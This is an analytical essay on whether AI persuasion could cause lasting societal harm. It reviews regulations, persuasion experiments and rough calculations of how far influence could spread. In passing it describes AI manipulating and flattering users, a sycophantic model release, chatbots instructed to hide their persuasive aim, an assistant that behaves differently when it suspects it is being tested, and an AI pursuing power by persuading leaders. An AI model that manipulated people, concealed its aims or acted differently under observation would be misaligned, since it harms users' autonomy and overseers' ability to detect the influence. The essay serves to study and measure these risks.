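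OpenAI used to track persuasion alongside biological weapons and cyberattacks, and rated GPT-4o a medium risk for it. When it revised its framework in April 2025, it said that persuasion no longer met its criteria for tracking. These require that a risk could cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that the harm would be either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI said it would instead manage persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

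OpenAI has a reasonable case, because the harm from persuasion depends on who uses a model and how, and monitoring may reveal this better than a test before release. But the criteria exclude harm that builds up slowly and could still be reversed, when intervention would do the most good. Nine days after the revision, OpenAI began releasing its sycophantic version of GPT-4o, and the promises it made after that episode address some of the same harms.

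Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. According to the Act's preamble, these harms may accumulate over time, and the bans can apply even if the company did not intend them.

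The chatbot that shamed Dana, the plumber, into taking a loan might break this law if she lived in Ireland and a court considered about £2,000 in extra interest a significant harm. A clingy goodbye that delays someone by a minute would be much harder to punish, unless the delays added up to a serious loss of sleep or money. The ban would cover almost no cases of gradual disempowerment, because it need not involve a deceptive technique or any one decision that a court could examine. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030*, EU negotiators agreed in May 2026 to delay the Act's obligations for high-risk systems until 2027. The ban is in Article 5, a separate part of the Act that was already in force.

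The EU code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, comes closer to the scenarios that worry Barnes. Developers of the most capable models who sign it must assess four listed risks, including "harmful manipulation", which the code describes as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour among large populations or important decision-makers. Harm that builds up over many conversations could qualify. The word "strategic" fits propaganda better than sycophancy, though the code also tells developers to look for risks that aren't on its list. They must decide before release whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria they set themselves. Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act's underlying duties are binding, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

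California's law, SB 243, is much more concrete. Companion chatbots must disclose that they are AI if a reasonable person might think they were human, and their operators must have a procedure for responding when users talk about suicide. If an operator knows a user is a child, the chatbot must suggest a break at least every three hours, and the operator must take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content. People injured by a violation can sue. From July 2027, operators must also report each year on how they handle suicidal users.

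An earlier draft would have required operators to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use of the chatbot, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill. The remaining rules cover crises and very long sessions. Leo talks to his companion for forty minutes every evening, so he would never see a break reminder even if he were fourteen. The law also doesn't require anyone to check whether he has stopped seeing his friends.

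## Does measured influence add up to a catastrophe?

AI can move political opinions by about ten points in a ten-minute conversation. For this influence to become a lasting catastrophe, it would have to reach most of a population, overcome people's wariness and rival persuaders, go uncorrected and never wear off. There is good evidence that AI can out-argue people in writing, and that people often don't notice when it misleads them. Whether these effects add up across a society depends mainly on how many people rely on the same few assistants. No measurement so far shows that the damage would be permanent.

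### From one conversation to a population

Suppose a campaign's chatbots reach 20 per cent of adults before an election and move each of them by 3 points on a 100-point scale. By polling day 35 per cent of the shift remains, and opposing campaigns cancel half of that. The average shift across the population is

$$0.20 \times 3 \times 0.35 \times 0.5 \approx 0.1 \text{ points}.$$

The 3 points and the 35 per cent are close to what researchers found in the 2024 American presidential race. The other two numbers are guesses, and 20 per cent is a high one, since few people would discuss policy with a campaign's chatbot unless someone paid them. If the vote came ten months later and only 14 per cent of the shift remained, as in the longest follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, the result would be 0.04 points.

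A shift of a tenth of a percentage point could decide a very close election. In 2000, George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. But bad weather could also have decided that election, and voters can replace a president after four years. In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects people had predicted from AI did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more.

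Producing more content doesn't necessarily change this. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan suggest in *Can AI persuade us?* that the main risk may come from the scale, speed and coordination of AI content, more than from how persuasive each message is. But the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier pointed out in an interview with 80,000 Hours that the internet already holds far more articles on any subject than anyone will read. Another thousand would hardly matter, because people's attention is limited.

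An assistant that most people consult every day already has their attention, which changes nearly every number in the calculation.

| Assumption | One campaign | One assistant that most people use daily |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people reached | 20% | 80% |
| Shift in each person's opinion | 3 points, once | 0.1 points every day |
| Share of a shift that remains after a month | 35% | 35%, but new shifts keep arriving |
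| Share that opposing influence cancels | Half | None |
| Average shift across the population | 0.1 points | 2.3 points |

In the second column, each user's total shift approaches

$$\frac{0.1}{1 - 0.35^{1/30}} \approx 2.9 \text{ points},$$

and 80 per cent of that is 2.3, more than twenty times the campaign's effect. The daily push of 0.1 points is invented, and nobody has measured whether such small pushes accumulate. Even if they do, the assistant would have to push every user by about 1.3 points a day, and never stop, to move the population's average by 30 points.

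Changes in opinion also have to lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on political behaviour, including whether people signed real petitions. But Hackenburg and colleagues note that AI's effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, so we can't infer from a 2-point shift in opinion how many votes or protests will follow.

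The argument from scale therefore fails for chatbots that approach strangers, but it could succeed for a single assistant that most of a country uses. Researchers could test this second case by giving people an assistant for six months that slightly favours one side of a harmless question, such as which of two holiday regions is nicer. The argument would be much stronger than the calculation suggests if the shift in people's opinions kept growing after the first few months, and much weaker if they soon stopped responding.

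### Is there a limit to persuasion?

On 19 October 2026 Elon Musk predicted on X that many people, possibly including himself, would get "one-shotted by super persuasive super intelligences". "One-shotted" is a video game term for being defeated by a single attack. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Even He Could Be 'One-Shotted' by Super intelligent AI* (2026) points out that Musk gave no evidence and named no system that could do this. Musk runs an AI company, but that isn't evidence for his prediction.

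A better reason to expect superhuman persuasion is that AI has overtaken people at one skill after another. Chess programs passed the world champion and kept improving, and persuasion may be following the same path. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled earlier studies and found too little evidence to say that AI and humans differed overall. Six months later, Hackenburg and colleagues reported that AI beat champion debaters in written conversation. Among people who initially opposed the position being argued, 48 per cent ended up supporting it after conversing with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the groups of human persuaders.

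Unlike a chess player, who has to answer every move, a person can stop reading an AI's messages. *Levels of superpersuasion*, a blog post, compares an AI that can only send text to a superhuman chess program that loses to a mediocre human when it plays with half its pieces. It quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who is confident that no intelligence could write ten words that would make him kill himself. The post ranks possible persuaders from a poor salesman up to a machine that can make a person do anything. According to the post, anything more persuasive than a charismatic leader who can speak personally to every follower would be surprising.

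The case for total control starts from the idea that every action has some brain state that would produce it, so perhaps some sequence of words would produce that state. Engineers can already design inputs that make an AI model give a wrong answer of their choosing, but they often do this by examining the model's internal numbers. A chatbot can't examine its user's brain and has access only to what the user types.

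Hackenburg's results suggest that reading time might limit how much an AI can persuade people by ordinary argument. Restricting the AI to human length and speed cut its factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its effect by about 4 points. If the number of claims explains the difference, tripling the claims added about 4 points. The relationship looks roughly logarithmic, so adding another 4 would take tripling them again, to more than 110. But the unrestricted AI already wrote about 1,900 words in a typical conversation. At 240 words a minute, that takes eight minutes to read, and the typical conversation lasted only 14, so people couldn't have read three times as much.

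Some evidence also suggests a limit to how persuasive a single message can be, since small models already match human writers, according to an article from Bocconi University. The article adds that conversation and repetition may raise this limit. AI could probably gain more influence through a long relationship than through a denser argument, though researchers have tested long relationships far less. *Reviewing the evidence on psychological manipulation by bots* similarly concludes that extreme persuasion of individuals is unlikely to be a serious threat for now, and that the long-term influence of AI companions needs more research.

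An AI might not need extraordinary persuasion to do great damage. *Slightly super persuasion will do* argues that people with ordinary human abilities have talked their way into ruling nations. An AI could back many ambitious people at once and drop those who failed. It could also concentrate on persuading the head of an AI company whose models write code that runs almost everywhere. In either case, the average influence measured across the population would hardly change.

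The essay describes a friend's objection that people adapt when someone finds a new way to gain power, unlike software, which stays vulnerable until somebody fixes it. For example, Lenin needed a war before he could take over Russia. The essay's answer is that an AI could wait for a crisis too. That seems right, but other people would also have AI advisers during the crisis, and the argument requires an AI that already wants power and can pursue it for years. A commenter also objects that evolution has shaped humans for persuasion much more than for mathematics, so AI should take longer to surpass us at persuasion. Hackenburg's experiments largely answer this objection for written argument, but not for founding a cult.

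There is good evidence that AI can out-argue experts in writing, but none that it could talk anyone into anything. The most informative test would keep the AI's messages at human length and speed as the models improved. If a later model beat the coached debaters by ten points under those limits, its advantage would have to come from something other than giving people more to read, and Musk's prediction would look less far-fetched.

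### Would people resist?

Mercier thinks AI will not make people much easier to mislead. He argues that animals evolve to stop sending signals that don't benefit them, and to stop attending to signals that usually harm them. Chimpanzees mostly ignore a human who points at something, because they have little reason to trust others. Humans depend on what others tell them, which would have been ruinous without ways to check it. Mercier calls these checks open vigilance. People consider whether a claim fits what they know, whether the argument for it is good, and whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning.

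When these checks fail, people usually keep the beliefs they have. Mercier therefore expects a world full of convincing fakes to make people stubborn rather than gullible. He points out that nearly all vaccine sceptics have heard the correct information and rejected it. He also says that fake news makes up at most 2 or 3 per cent of what circulates on social networks, and most of its readers already hold extreme views.

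Stubbornness would also be harmful, because people who trust nobody ignore true warnings too. In *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, Simon worries less about AI swinging elections than about governments, parties and news organisations using it carelessly, which could reduce trust in all of them.

The usual reply to Mercier is that people evolved to judge other people. Maynard (2026) argues in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse* that a chatbot's fluency and patience are real, but are weaker evidence of knowledge and care than they would be in a person. A human who explains pensions fluently has probably studied them, and one who patiently answers twenty questions probably cares about you. A chatbot can do both with almost no effort, and it has no visible stake in the answer, so nothing prompts suspicion. Maynard presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested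 directly.

An assistant also earns trust by being right. Priya has asked hers 500 questions about train times, recipes and spreadsheets, and every answer worked. She now asks which party's tax plan would leave her better off. Before she started using the assistant, she thought there was a 5 per cent chance that the company behind it slanted political answers. An honest assistant and one that misleads people only about politics would both have got the 500 questions right, so her estimate should still be 5 per cent. The answers show that the assistant is competent, but they aren't evidence that it is honest where she can't check. It would be very natural for her to trust it on taxes anyway.

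Mercier accepts that conversation can change minds. He thinks the philosopher Peter Singer would persuade more people by talking to each of them than he does through his books, because he could answer their objections. Mercier doubted that anyone could do this on a large scale, since people have so little time. That doubt is less convincing now that hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week.

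A July 2026 experiment shows what does make people wary. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on a campaign's behalf. One group saw no label, a second saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and a third saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its persuasive goal.

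| What people saw | Shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 |
| AI label | 13.1 |
| AI label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label made no difference, probably because at least 98 per cent of every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Reading the AI's instructions, which revealed what it was trying to do, halved its effect and did not make people leave the conversation earlier. This supports Mercier, since people resisted more when they had a reason to. But half of the effect remained even though they had read that the chatbot would conceal its aim. The experiment also used policies on which earlier participants had been fairly easy to persuade, and the warning may become less effective once people see it every day.

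People don't seem to become wary just by using AI. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a model's political slant influenced people about equally whether or not they were familiar with such models or trusted them. Maynard thinks people could learn to discount AI as they learned to discount advertising, but they would need to notice its mistakes. Asking a model to justify itself may not help much. MIT Sloan describes professionals who challenged a model's output and received flattery and confident reassurance.

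Mercier's argument is well supported for propaganda from strangers, but it applies only conditionally to an assistant that people rely on. A direct test would let people use a reliable assistant for months and then have it make harmless false claims about something they couldn't check. If they believed these no more readily than claims from an unfamiliar chatbot, Mercier's argument would extend to assistants. If they kept believing the claims even after catching the assistant in a lie, that would seriously weaken his argument.

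### When rival persuaders cancel out

If two equally persuasive chatbots argue opposite sides to the same person, their effects may roughly cancel, but most people don't put every question to two assistants. Suppose half of a country uses an assistant that moves its users 3 points to the left, and the other half uses one that moves them 3 points to the right. The national average doesn't change, but the two halves end up 6 points further apart. A poll that reported only the average would not show this divergence.

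Consulting several assistants helps only if they make different mistakes. If five assistants had slants of +4, +1, 0, −2 and −3 points on some question, the average would be zero, and a person who weighed all five equally would get a balanced view. If all five companies had trained their models on the same skewed material, and this added 3 points to each slant, the average would be 3, and consulting more assistants trained on it would not reduce that. The person would also be more confident, having heard much the same thing from five apparently independent sources.

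Errors could line up in this way if companies train their models on each other's output, or if many apps run on one company's model. A shared interest could have the same effect. AI companies compete for customers, but none of them gains much by correcting a rival's assistant when it plays down the case for regulating AI.

Who owns a system matters even when both sides of a dispute use it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the supplier can decide which positions its model will argue for. Two campaigns might pay the same price for the same model, yet it would argue much more persuasively for one than for the other.

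Competition would favour the truth if true claims were more persuasive than false ones, but the evidence for this is weak. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues found in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) that AI can also talk people into conspiracy theories, and in Hackenburg's experiments true and false claims were about equally persuasive.

Mercier's better argument for competition doesn't require readers to spot lies themselves. Historically, when an American town had only one newspaper, it could print something false without anyone exposing it. Where there were several, rivals had a reason to expose falsehoods, and a paper that lied lost its reputation. This works as long as the government lets rivals publish. Mercier thinks Russia built support for its invasion of Ukraine mostly by keeping foreign media from changing people's minds, and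 much less by brainwashing them.

So rival persuaders protect people only if they reach the same people, make different mistakes and are free to expose each other. Researchers could test whether the leading assistants make different mistakes by asking them thousands of questions whose answers will become known later. If the assistants mostly erred in the same direction, competition would be much less reassuring than the number of companies suggests. Researchers could also use usage records to find out how many people ever check one assistant against another built on a different model.

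### "You would not notice"

People sometimes argue that a lack of complaints should not reassure us, because the best manipulation would be invisible. This is partly right. Hackenburg's participants could barely tell whether the AI's claims were false, and someone perfectly misled by an AI would feel that they had learned something.

If manipulation would certainly go unnoticed, people are equally likely to notice nothing whether or not it is happening. Someone who thought there was a 10 per cent chance that their assistant was manipulating them should still think so after a year in which nothing seemed wrong. Treating that year as a sign of skilful manipulation makes the claim impossible to disprove, because both complaints and silence would then support it.

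One person may be unable to notice an influence that researchers can easily measure by comparing groups. Researchers could not detect the invented push of 0.1 points from a single day's use in an ordinary experiment. If opinions typically vary by 20 points, they would need about 630,000 people in each group for a good chance of finding it. After three months, however, the pushes would have added up to about 2.8 points, and 800 people in each group would be enough. An influence strong enough to reshape a society should therefore be strong enough to detect, provided that researchers can compare people who use the assistant with people who don't.

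Several observable signs would count as evidence:

- People who use different versions of an assistant, assigned at random, drift apart in their opinions.
- Opinions change among users who receive an update, but not among those still waiting for it.
- The assistant is accurate when users can check its answers, while its errors on other questions mostly favour one side.
- The assistant gives different advice when it has clues that it is being tested.
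- People change their minds back when they learn who chose the advice and why.

The first two signs would show influence but not manipulation, because a good teacher also changes opinions. The other three help distinguish manipulation from other kinds of influence. They would be most convincing together, particularly if the errors favoured the company that owned the assistant.

Companies hold most of the data for these tests, so the lack of such findings today is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong. That is a good reason to give outside researchers access to the data, but the secrecy is not itself evidence of harm. Detecting harm would be harder if the same AI also designed the surveys, analysed the results and summarised them for the government. Researchers would then need to collect and analyse at least some data without it.

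Good evidence shows that people often fail to notice when an AI misleads them, but this failure is not evidence that AIs probably are misleading them. A large, well-run comparison could provide that evidence if it found a consistent drift towards the interests of an assistant's owner. If several such comparisons found no drift, it would be reasonable to worry less.

### What would make the damage permanent

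The effects that researchers have measured mostly fade within months. For a false belief or a harmful dependence to last for ever, all of these would have to hold:

1. The influence continues, because its effects would otherwise wear off.
2. People can't switch to another source of advice, or never want to.
3. Each new generation acquires the same belief or dependence.
4. The belief doesn't cause failures that people can trace back to it.
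5. No unaffected society remains that could offer help or an example of something better.
6. Whoever controls the influence keeps the same aim through every change of leader, owner and model.

The six conditions are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities could understate the chance that all of them hold. If each had a 50 per cent chance, multiplying would give $0.5^6$, or about 1.6 per cent. A world government that banned rival assistants would also run the schools and leave no outsiders, so one event could satisfy most of the list. The chance of permanent damage would then depend mainly on whether such a government could arise and last.

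Manipulation could also weaken people's ability to correct mistakes, which would make it harder to undo. In *Risks from AI persuasion*, Barnes worries that persuasive AI might damage the way people reflect on their beliefs and values, even if developers solve a narrow version of the alignment problem. Maynard describes how this could start. People ask a chatbot what is true, then whether an argument is good, and finally which sources to trust, at which point they are relying on the chatbot to judge its own reliability.

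There is little evidence that AI is weakening people's critical thinking. Maynard cites a 2025 study of 666 people in which those who used AI more showed less critical thinking, but notes that people who dislike thinking critically may use AI more. Such a loss could also be reversed. If a generation grew up unable to judge an argument without help, teachers could still teach the next one, as long as some people had kept the skill and others could see why it was worth having.

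Children are the hardest case to judge. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Mercier, asked what would happen to people who grow up with AI content and no earlier experience to compare it with. Mercier answered that he and Wiblin had grown up with doctored photographs and still trust pictures in *The New York Times*, because the paper would lose its reputation if it published fakes. That is a good answer about fake pictures, but it's less convincing about an AI tutor that has taught a child since age four and may also have taught the child which newspapers to trust.

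Public opinion can change deeply and stay changed. Mercier's example is the growing acceptance of gay marriage over about forty years, as people talked about it repeatedly with family, friends and colleagues. An assistant that took part in as many conversations might have a comparable effect. But the same example shows that a majority view can be overturned within a lifetime.

The evidence does not support the claim that today's chatbots are causing permanent harm to humanity. AI influence could become permanent only if most of the six conditions held at once, and none of them now holds worldwide. The most worrying experimental result would be that people keep an assistant's slant for years after they stop using it, which would make the first condition less necessary. Outside the laboratory, the clearest warning would be a powerful government that required every school to use one AI tutor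 and made it a crime to use any other.
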